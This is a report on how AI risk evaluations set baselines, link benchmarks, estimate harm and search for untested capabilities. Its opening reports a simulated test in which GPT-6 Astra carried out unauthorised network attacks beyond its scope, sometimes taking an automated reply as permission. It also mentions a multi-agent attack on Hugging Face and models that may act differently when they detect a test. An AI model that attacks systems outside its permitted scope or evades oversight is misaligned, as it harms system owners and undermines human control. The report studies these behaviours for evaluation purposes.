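| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

Without results from the older models, nobody could tell how much of the 29.2% was due to Astra and how much to the simulation. GPT-5.5's zero makes it unlikely that the scenario was so provocative that any capable model would attack, and Sol's 6.3% shows that the behaviour had begun before Astra but was much rarer. AISI could not have taken these figures from old records, because the test did not exist when the older models came out.

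Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of its attacks may therefore have come from misreading an ambiguous answer. But it still occasionally completed attacks after AISI had rewritten the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

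The gap between Astra and Sol is probably too large to be chance. If AISI ran both models the same number of times, the smallest number of runs per model that fits both percentages is 48, with Astra completing 14 attacks and Sol 3. If the two models were equally likely to complete an attack, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time.

It is harder to know whether Astra was more inclined to attack or just better at it. If both models had started an attack in 40% of runs, and Sol had completed 16% of its attacks and Astra 73%, the results would roughly match AISI's figures with no difference in inclination. Astra is certainly the better hacker. In a later AISI test that instructed the models to break into a well-defended simulated network, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).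 But AISI also found that Astra carried out various kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models, which suggests that it was more inclined to attack too. Separate figures for attacks started and attacks completed would help settle the question.

OpenAI compared the same two models and got the opposite result. It based its own test on the Hugging Face incident, giving models difficult or impossible tasks without the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond its permitted scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both organisations used Sol as the baseline, so the disagreement must come from what they tested and how.

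*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI trained away the failures it knew about without fixing the underlying problem. As evidence, it notes that Astra's advantage over Sol shrinks to a factor of two or three in more realistic work settings. This reading is plausible, but the post overstates its case in saying the pattern is hard to explain any other way. Astra may have recognised one or both tests as artificial, which AISI considers the main limitation of its own results. A model that detects a simulation might behave better because it is being observed, or worse because nothing in the simulation is real. AISI and OpenAI could narrow down the explanations by running each other's tests on all three models.

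## Ways to update a baseline without losing the comparison

When evaluators replace a baseline or a test, they usually can no longer compare new results with earlier ones. AISI avoided this problem in its simulated attack test by running two older models alongside Astra. Researchers have proposed several other solutions, but developers have adopted few of them.

### Reporting two differences

A developer could publish two figures for every model: the rise over a fixed pre-AI baseline and the rise over the best models already available. Readers could then see when small increases had added up to a large one, and the developer could still point out that similar models exist. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends only that developers say which baseline they use.

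A new model can raise success rates relative to an old baseline but lower them relative to a current one. Suppose novices complete a harmful task 5% of the time with 2021 tools, 40% with the best available model, and 32% with a new, cheaper model.

Rise over the tools of 2021: 32 − 5 = +27 points

Rise over the best available model: 32 − 40 = −8 points

Both figures are correct. Attackers who can already use the stronger model gain little from the new one, but the new model is still dangerous in its own right. If the stronger model were withdrawn by its developer and no other good model were on the market, the second figure would rise from −8 to +27 even though the new model hadn't changed. The new model's developer should therefore use the +27 to decide whether the model is dangerous, and the −8 only to estimate what withholding it would achieve.

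The opposite pattern can occur if the fixed baseline includes the weaker supplier checks of 2021. Suppose novices succeeded 10% of the time that year, but now succeed 3% of the time with the best existing model and 5% with the new one. Comparing the new model with the 2021 baseline would misleadingly suggest that it lowers risk by 5 points, when it actually adds 2 points to today's risk.

Publishing both figures would also make it harder for a risk to drop out of a safety framework unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum says frameworks are especially valuable when a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". If "existing tools" includes last month's models, a new model that helps with biological weapons could stop meeting that description once several companies had released similarly dangerous models.

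The main drawback is that each trial needs a third group. With 150 volunteers, a developer would have three groups of 50 instead of two groups of 75, which makes the margin of error on each comparison about 22% wider. Restoring the original precision would take 225 volunteers. The developer also has to choose which existing model to use. Koessler and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a baseline with current AI should include the company's own systems or only those of its competitors. If a company counts its own and has already released a dangerous model, the measured difference between its new model and existing AI can be smaller, so it should at least name the model it used.

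No developer appears to publish both figures routinely. OpenAI came close when it judged gpt-oss against both a fixed threshold and existing open models, but it didn't test anyone using 2021 tools. Anthropic's duty to acknowledge significant absolute risk, even when a model adds little to it, has a similar purpose but doesn't require either figure.

### Linking old tests to new ones

Developers also have to replace tests that have become too easy. To keep the results comparable, they can run some old models on the new tests and keep some old tasks in the new set, as METR did when it enlarged its suite.

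The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this on a larger scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its underlying method, which they developed with funding from Google DeepMind, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models didn't need a score on every benchmark, but the researchers excluded any with three or fewer scores because those models would do little to connect the benchmarks.

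The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model's ECI score has to rise by about 35 points for it to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI. Steep benchmarks are better for separating similar models, while shallow ones are better for linking models several generations apart.

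Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The scores alone can't fix the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty wouldn't change the predictions. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a temperature scale.

A small invented example shows how the link works. Assume that both tests have a slope of 0.1.

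| Model | Old test (difficulty 130) | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not taken | 130 |
| B | 88% | 50% | 150 |
| C | not taken | 88% | 170 |

The old test shows that B is 20 points above A. B, at 150, scores 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty must also be 150, and C's score of 88% then puts C at 170. A and C have no test in common, but because B took both tests, we can work out that C is 40 points above A.

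Now suppose that the new test is much harder and has 100 questions. A and B both score zero, and C scores 50%. C's capability equals the new test's difficulty, but that difficulty is unknown. It is probably at least 185, because B would be likely to get at least one question right on an easier test, but it could be 200 or 300. C is therefore probably at least 35 points ahead of B, with no upper limit on the gap. Giving C the old test wouldn't help, because C would score almost 100% whether its capability was 200 or 300. Evaluators need a test of intermediate difficulty. If B scored 18% on one and C scored 88%, and the slope was again 0.1, C would be about 35 points ahead.

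Real benchmarks have the same problem. Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. They think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. In AISI's test, Sol's score of 6.3% was a more useful link than GPT-5.5's score of zero.

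There is some evidence that linked scores are meaningful. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons, on a logarithmic scale. Their conversion formula gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 4 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours, both close to METR's figures.

A single overall score can still hide a dangerous speciality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. A model that was excellent at virology and mediocre at everything else might look unremarkable. A LessWrong post, *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human*, describes a version of the index with four axes instead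 of one. It also places human baselines on the same scale as the models, so readers can compare a model with people as well as with other AI systems.

ECI scores can also change after publication. Epoch AI recalculates them all as results come in, so a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI may also eventually choose different fixed points. If a company set a capability threshold at an ECI score of 160, the level of capability that score represents could change without the company deciding to change it. To prevent this, the company would need to keep a copy of the data and calculations from the day it set the threshold.

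Of these proposals, linking has been used the most in practice. But the ECI covers general ability, and nobody seems to publish a comparable scale for biological weapons or hacking. To build one, developers would have to share results from sensitive tests and keep their old models available.

### Estimating the baseline directly

Even a good capability scale doesn't show how much harm an AI model could do. A quantitative risk model is meant to estimate this, and its builders have to write down the baseline as a set of numbers. Anterola and colleagues use nearly the same calculation as the earlier toy formula (attempts × chance of success × harm) for each type of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds detail by separating the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes, and by dividing an attack into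 steps. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity, and a computer combines many random draws from those ranges into a range for the total.

Here is a simple version with invented numbers:

| | Without AI | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 100 | 300 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 5% |
| Harm per success | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $150 million |

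AI adds $130 million a year. A trial comparing two groups of volunteers would detect only the rise from 2% to 5%, which is worth $30 million at the original 100 attempts. The risk model also includes the extra attempts, although someone has to estimate them.

This approach makes a baseline easy to update because each number can change separately. If better defences halved both success rates, the developer could enter 1% and 2.5% and find that AI now adds $65 million. It could then recalculate its older models' figures the same way to keep old and new results comparable.

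Anterola and colleagues also adjust for how a company releases a model. They assign an exposure factor of 1 to a model that anyone can use through an online service, a lower factor to one restricted to trusted users, and potentially a higher factor to an open-weight model. The same model can therefore add very different amounts of harm depending on how the company releases it.

The estimates are weak. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of about $500 billion a year in global damage without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which they treat as a lower bound. California and New York define a catastrophic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than $1 billion in damage. An additional loss of $1 billion would be 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline, too small to detect in the annual total.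 *A Methodology* suggests comparing predictions with actual damage, which would expose a forecast of a tenfold rise that never happened, but not an error of a few percent.

Biological estimates are even harder to check. *A Methodology* notes that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. If a given kind of attack had not happened in 20 years, its true rate could still be as high as about 15% a year, at 95% confidence. A model that raised the annual chance from 0.1% to 1% would be consistent with that record. Biological estimates therefore depend on expert judgement, which poorly predicted the control group's results in the laboratory trial. Anterola and colleagues were probably right not to propose a number for biology.

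These methods have mostly not been put into practice yet. The research group SaferAI has applied its methodology to hacking, while Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as illustrative. Among the developers they reviewed, Google DeepMind comes closest to using such a method, with a hacking threshold that refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. But the threshold contains no figure, and OpenAI's hacking thresholds don't specify a comparison.

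### A cap on total risk

The choice of baseline would matter less if developers had to keep total risk below a fixed limit. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related approach that groups AI systems by expected harm and sets each group's required safeguards in advance.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, develop a risk budget for a single AI system in use. They define risk as expected harm over a period and divide the budget into separate limits for the system's data, hardware and model. Suppose each limit is 2 units, and the estimated risks are 3, 1 and 1. The total of 5 is below the overall budget of 6, but the data's risk exceeds its limit, so the system needs correcting.

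Banerjee and Raju's monitoring software predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings and checks for departures from those predictions. It then estimates which component is probably responsible and can restrict that component, for example by changing which datasets or computing resources the system may use. The software can't observe the risk directly. Banerjee and Raju prove that a system will stay within its budget with high probability, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the restrictions work and that the risk estimates are well calibrated, which nobody can yet achieve for rare catastrophes.

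A budget for each system wouldn't stop risk creep either, because all five models in the earlier example could stay within budgets of 3 units each. Governments could set one budget for the whole industry, but they would have to decide how to divide it among competing companies.

An overall cap also requires an estimate of the risk that existed before the first model. With a cap of 12 units in the same example, developers could release all five models if the starting risk, R₀, was 1, but only one if R₀ was 10. R₀ could be hard to establish because, as *MARIA* points out, even a long-established process may be considered safe only by convention. Governments could instead cap the risk that AI has added since a certain date. This wouldn't require R₀, but it would just be a frozen baseline with a limit.

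No developer or regulator appears to enforce a numerical cap on total catastrophic risk from AI. Anthropic has to report absolute risk but has set no maximum. The definitions in the California and New York laws set a minimum size for the harm but no limit on its probability.

### Review dates and published reasons

A developer can keep its baseline fixed for now and commit to reviewing it on a set date. It can also name events that trigger an earlier review, such as every new model exceeding the baseline or the old models becoming impossible to run. It should choose these triggers in advance, because otherwise it could revise the baseline just when a model was about to cross a threshold. Anthropic reworded its rate baseline a week before a Risk Report's cut-off date, which raised the suspicion that it had done this.

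EU and California rules on reviewing and changing frameworks don't mention baselines specifically, but they apply to any baseline in a framework. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must assess their framework at least every 12 months, record how and why they changed it, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days. California requires large developers to publish a changed framework and a justification within 30 days of any material modification.

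Companies' published explanations of framework revisions often leave out important changes. Zhu compared successive versions of company frameworks and found 392 material changes in eight revisions that companies had explained publicly. The explanations did not clearly identify 64% of these changes, and 30% were not mentioned even in general terms. Companies were less open about weakening commitments, with 70% of those changes not clearly identified, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened commitments.

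Google DeepMind's threshold for automated AI research once used a dated baseline, referring to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company later replaced the dates and the multiple with "historical rates", though it said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The new wording is much vaguer and leaves unclear whether 2025 counts as historical, although AI may already have been speeding up research by then.

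Zhu's percentages are approximate because no second person checked the coding independently. Claude models did the first round of coding under Zhu's supervision, and AI models also did the reliability checks. The models' coding often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the 30% figure is more dependable than the 64%. Zhu also found no improvement after California's law took effect in January 2026, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law.

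Zhu recommends requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, which marks every difference between two versions, meets most of this requirement. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in February 2026.

Knowing that a baseline's year has changed doesn't let readers convert the old results, so the developer should also measure the old and new baselines on the same test before dropping the old one. Suppose 2021 tools score 10 and 2024 tools score 25. If the next model scores 50, it is 25 points above the 2024 tools, and adding the 15-point difference between the baselines puts it 40 points above the 2021 tools. Statisticians do something similar when they replace the basket of goods in a price index. The conversion works only while the test stays the same, so a developer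 that also wants to change the test should do so separately. No developer appears to have promised to measure both baselines, though doing so would usually require little more than one extra round of testing.

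## Ways to find capabilities that no test covers

Changing a baseline doesn't add a test, so it can't reveal an untested ability like the coordination of copies in the earlier table. To find such abilities, evaluators need methods that examine or extend the list of tests.

### Mapping tests against a list of risks

The simplest method is to list the capabilities that matter for risk, sort existing test questions under them, and see which capabilities have no questions. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues did this in *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) with the 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks. The largest was MMLU, a set of academic and professional exam questions, and the newest was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts.

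Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers tested three AI models against those labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts best, with a kappa score of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then used that model to label the whole collection.

| Capability or tendency | Questions |
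|---|---|
| Stating false information as fact (hallucination) | over 100,000 |
| Offensive hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

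The zeros are fairly convincing. Gemini missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts assigned. If the collection had contained five questions about evading oversight, and Gemini had an independent 24% chance of missing each one, it would have missed all five less than 0.1% of the time. But Gemini could have failed to recognise a whole category, and a sample of 597 questions may have included too few of the rare kinds to reveal this.

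The large numbers are less reliable. Gemini counted 9,502 questions as tests of handling images, sound and other media, but most of them came from MMLU and only describe things like diagrams in words. It also labelled 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use abilities harmfully, which an academic exam is unlikely to test. It gave the hallucination label to the same number and the unreliability label to 1,855, so it probably applied all three labels to mostly the same questions.

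Prandi and colleagues matched 844 questions to the risk of losing control of an AI system. Of these, 813 came under "misalignment", and most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories. The other 31 questions are fewer than one in 6,000 of the whole collection.

The study shows that a developer can't demonstrate that its model is safe by reporting scores on well-known public benchmarks. It doesn't establish that developers never test these abilities, because it left out coding benchmarks, confidential evaluations, and the SecureBio biology tests that its own survey found OpenAI and Anthropic using. METR and AISI's tests would fill some of the empty rows.

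A map can reveal gaps only under headings already on its list. The EU's list includes collusion between AI systems, so a developer that had mapped its tests against it before July 2026 would have had some warning of the kind of behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier warnings that risk taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness, and a map with every row filled could do the same if an ability is missing from the list.

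### Using one model to invent tests for another

Evaluators can avoid relying on a fixed list by having an AI model invent the tests. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the model that invents tasks the scientist and the one that attempts them the subject. The scientist receives a random selection of earlier tasks and proposes a new type of task, with instructions and a way to score it. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if it isn't new enough. Otherwise the subject attempts the task several times, and the results go into an archive that the scientist draws on in later rounds.

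With GPT-4o as both the scientist and the model being tested, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new types of task at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to do three arithmetic operations in sequence. At the end of the run, the scientist still classified about 20% of its proposals as new, so the search was not exhausted.

Lu and colleagues surveyed people to check the results, and the participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automated scoring, which had an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 accounts for both false positives and false negatives, and a perfect score is 1). The automated judge was slightly too lenient, and its scores matched people's less often on tasks they rated very difficult. That is a serious weakness for finding new capabilities, because a new capability regime is most likely to show up in very difficult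 tasks.

The number of tasks found doesn't measure the subject's ability, since the archive includes failures as well as successes. When GPT-4o invented tasks for Llama 3 8B, a much weaker model, it found 1,395, slightly more than it had found for itself. The choice of scientist affects the number more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 2,873 new types of task for GPT-4o, over twice as many as GPT-4o had found for itself, and they were more varied. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientists and using the method alongside existing tests.

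Each of these tasks consisted of one written prompt and one written answer, so they could not have revealed an ability that appears only when a model uses tools for hours or works with hundreds of copies of itself. Lu and colleagues propose extending the method to agents. A scientist model that looks for surprising behaviour may well find some, so after the incidents of 2026, anyone who tries this should use a sealed simulation.

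Testing everything a scientist can invent soon becomes expensive. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, tried to reduce this cost in mathematics. OpenAI's o4-mini divided the subject into 78 capabilities and wrote 8,529 tasks to test them. The researchers then placed the capabilities on a map where similar ones were close together, and used a statistical model to predict the score at each point and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. At each step they tested the capability that would most reduce the uncertainty across the whole map.

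They also checked 180 of the tasks by hand. The automated checker was right about 165 (91.7%). It wrongly rejected 14 good tasks and accepted one bad one.

This method assumes that a model scores similarly on similar capabilities, which might not be true of a surprising new ability. Suppose a model would score 90 on an untested capability but scores 20 on every tested capability around it. The statistical model will confidently predict a score of about 20, so the evaluator will test other capabilities instead. Afkanpour and colleagues also used a fixed list of capabilities in their experiments, though they plan to let the system add to it as it runs. So far, their work is better suited to covering a known field efficiently than to finding an unknown one.

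### Estimating what nobody has seen

Evaluators can also use the results of a search to estimate how much it has missed. Suppose testers record 200 findings about a model and sort them into kinds. Some kinds come up many times, but 30 of the findings are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is

30 ÷ 200 = 15%

If one of the 200 findings is removed at random, there is a 15% chance that its kind does not appear among the other 199, because 30 of the findings are the only ones of their kind. The next finding should have about the same chance of being a new kind. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper from 2023, formally defines the quantity being estimated, which it calls the missing mass.

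In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied a refined version of this estimate to language models. They prompted each model 30,000 times for the names of 20 mathematical theorems, checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear in a hundred times as many answers. GPT-4o had named 702 theorems and GPT-3.5 had named 868, but the estimated totals were 1,189 and 1,064. The newer model, GPT-4o, could therefore probably name more theorems than GPT-3.5, even though fewer had appeared in its answers. Across nine models, 19% to 84% of the estimated total had already appeared.

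These figures depend on what counts as one kind of finding. When Li and colleagues accepted lemmas, laws and formulas as well as theorems, GPT-4o's share fell from 59% to 40%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports that with fine groupings, nearly every item was its own kind and the estimated chance of finding something new stayed near 100%, while coarser groupings of the same data gave limited totals. In the example with 200 findings, a tester who merged similar kinds until only 10 findings were unique would cut the estimate from 15% to 5% without learning anything about the model. Evaluators should therefore fix the grouping rules before they count.

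Testers should also be careful about when they stop, because if they recalculate the estimate every day and stop once it looks low enough, they will tend to stop on a day when it is low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an estimator for failures that stays valid whenever testers decide to stop, which suits release decisions better than one that requires them to fix the number of tests in advance.

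The largest problem is that the standard estimate assumes every finding is an independent draw from the same distribution. Findings about an old model can't reveal what a new one has gained. Suppose the 200 findings came from the old model, and a fifth of what testers would find in its successor comes from an ability the old model lacked. If the other four-fifths follow the old pattern, the chance that the next finding is new is

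0.2 + (0.8 × 0.15) = 32%

The old estimate of 15% was correct for the old model but is less than half the right figure for the new one. The testers could not have predicted this from the old data, because the new ability had no chance of appearing in it. The same problem arises if the model stays the same but its circumstances change. Testers could run thousands of tests on isolated agents, bring the missing mass close to zero, and still learn nothing about what agents do when they can leave each other messages.

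The estimate also weights behaviours by how often they occur, not by how much harm they do. Even a missing mass of 0.01% means about 1,000 cases of unseen behaviour over 10 million uses. Attackers look for the cases that testers missed, so their uses aren't a random sample.

A more promising use is to run the same search on an old and a new model and compare the results. If 15% of the old model's findings were unlike any of its others, but 32% of the new model's findings match nothing in the old archive, something has probably changed, even if nobody has a name for it yet. That would be a good reason to investigate before release.

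### Expert probing and observation after release

Experts can look for abilities that neither a list nor a scientist model would suggest, but they tend to do better with some structure. Ziosi and colleagues describe hazard and operability studies, in which a group applies prompts such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a system to imagine how it could depart from its design. In an AI evaluation, this method raises two questions that turned out to matter in July 2026. Applying "more" to the number of agents leads experts to ask what a thousand of them might do together, and applying "no" to supervision leads them to ask what happens if nobody acts on an alert.

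The right prompts are easy to choose in hindsight, though. Ten features and five prompts give 50 questions, which a team could discuss in a few days. But the attack on Hugging Face resulted from several conditions at once, including impossible tasks, a way to communicate and a model trained to persist. Finding such a combination could mean discussing the questions together, and 50 questions make 1,225 pairs and far more groups of three. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that these techniques were developed for simpler, more predictable systems.

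Observation after release covers far more conversations than testing can. If an unexpected behaviour occurs in one conversation in 100,000, testers who try 1,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. In 10 million conversations with real users, it should occur about 100 times. But some harm may already have happened by then, and the developer has to be able to see what people do, which it usually can't when they run an open-weight model on their own computers. Watching customers also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, like the one responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack, so companies need to monitor their own use as well.

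Public incident reports can help other developers learn from these cases. Ziosi and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD. Many such databases rely on voluntary reports, so they probably contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or the most severe. They also can't include events that have never happened. Still, an incident at one company can become the basis for a test that every other company can use, as AISI's simulated attack test shows.

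Developers have promised little of this in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve companies' frameworks, and most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would have scored 47%, which means companies could close much of the shortfall by adopting each other's practices.

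The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. OpenAI, for example, has added evaluations since the review, but it did so in response to failures. It appears not to have released a new version of its framework that includes a standing duty to search for unknown risks. Without that duty, the effort could lapse once the failures are no longer recent.

### Cost and false alarms

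The main objection to open-ended search is that a developer can always invent another task, and each one uses computing power and staff time that could go towards known dangers. A wide search also produces false alarms. Suppose that a monitor checks the 10 million conversations above, catches 90 of the 100 real cases, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be real. Staff who have to read every flag may start to ignore them, which would be worse than using a narrower monitor that people trust.

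*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to limit the burden of evaluation. Its two lead authors work at the European AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. EU law requires regulators' demands to be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation must therefore provide useful information about a risk, be no more burdensome than any equally effective alternative, and not impose a burden that clearly outweighs its benefit. The paper suggests starting with less demanding tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are inconclusive, the tests are saturated or the risk looks higher. For hacking, a regulator might begin with a test that points the model to the relevant code, and require realistic attacks on complete systems only if the model does well.

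Their paper doesn't discuss searches for unknown capabilities, but the same approach could work there. At ten cents a task, a run like that of Lu and colleagues costs a few hundred dollars at most. If the automated judge wrongly recorded success on 3% of 1,330 tasks, there would be about 40 false alarms. If a second, independent check caught nine out of ten of these, experts would have about four left to examine, along with the real successes. The two checks would have to be independent, since two similar models may make the same mistakes. Experts could also set aside anything the previous model could already do.

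However, applying proportionality strictly could count against open-ended search. Mougan and colleagues want an evaluation to be specific, meaning closely tied to the risk it assesses, and a search for unknown abilities can't be tied to a risk that nobody has identified. Starting with tests that use few resources is also less safe when searching for unknown abilities. A model that fails an easy hacking test is unlikely to pass a hard one, but a model that does nothing surprising in single written answers might still do something surprising as one of a thousand agents. A developer therefore can't treat a small search that finds nothing as a reason to stop.

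Where evaluators have no earlier estimate of the risk, Mougan and colleagues would let them choose evaluations based on early indicators, such as how the developer trained the model and how widely people will use it. They also give considerable weight to the EU's precautionary principle, under which evaluators continue until they are confident enough in their estimate. These two ideas suggest reserving a fixed share of every evaluation budget for open-ended search, and increasing it when a developer changes its training method, gives a model new tools or plans to run many copies together. Evaluators can see these changes before anyone knows which abilities they will produce, and a developer could add them to its existing triggers for retesting.
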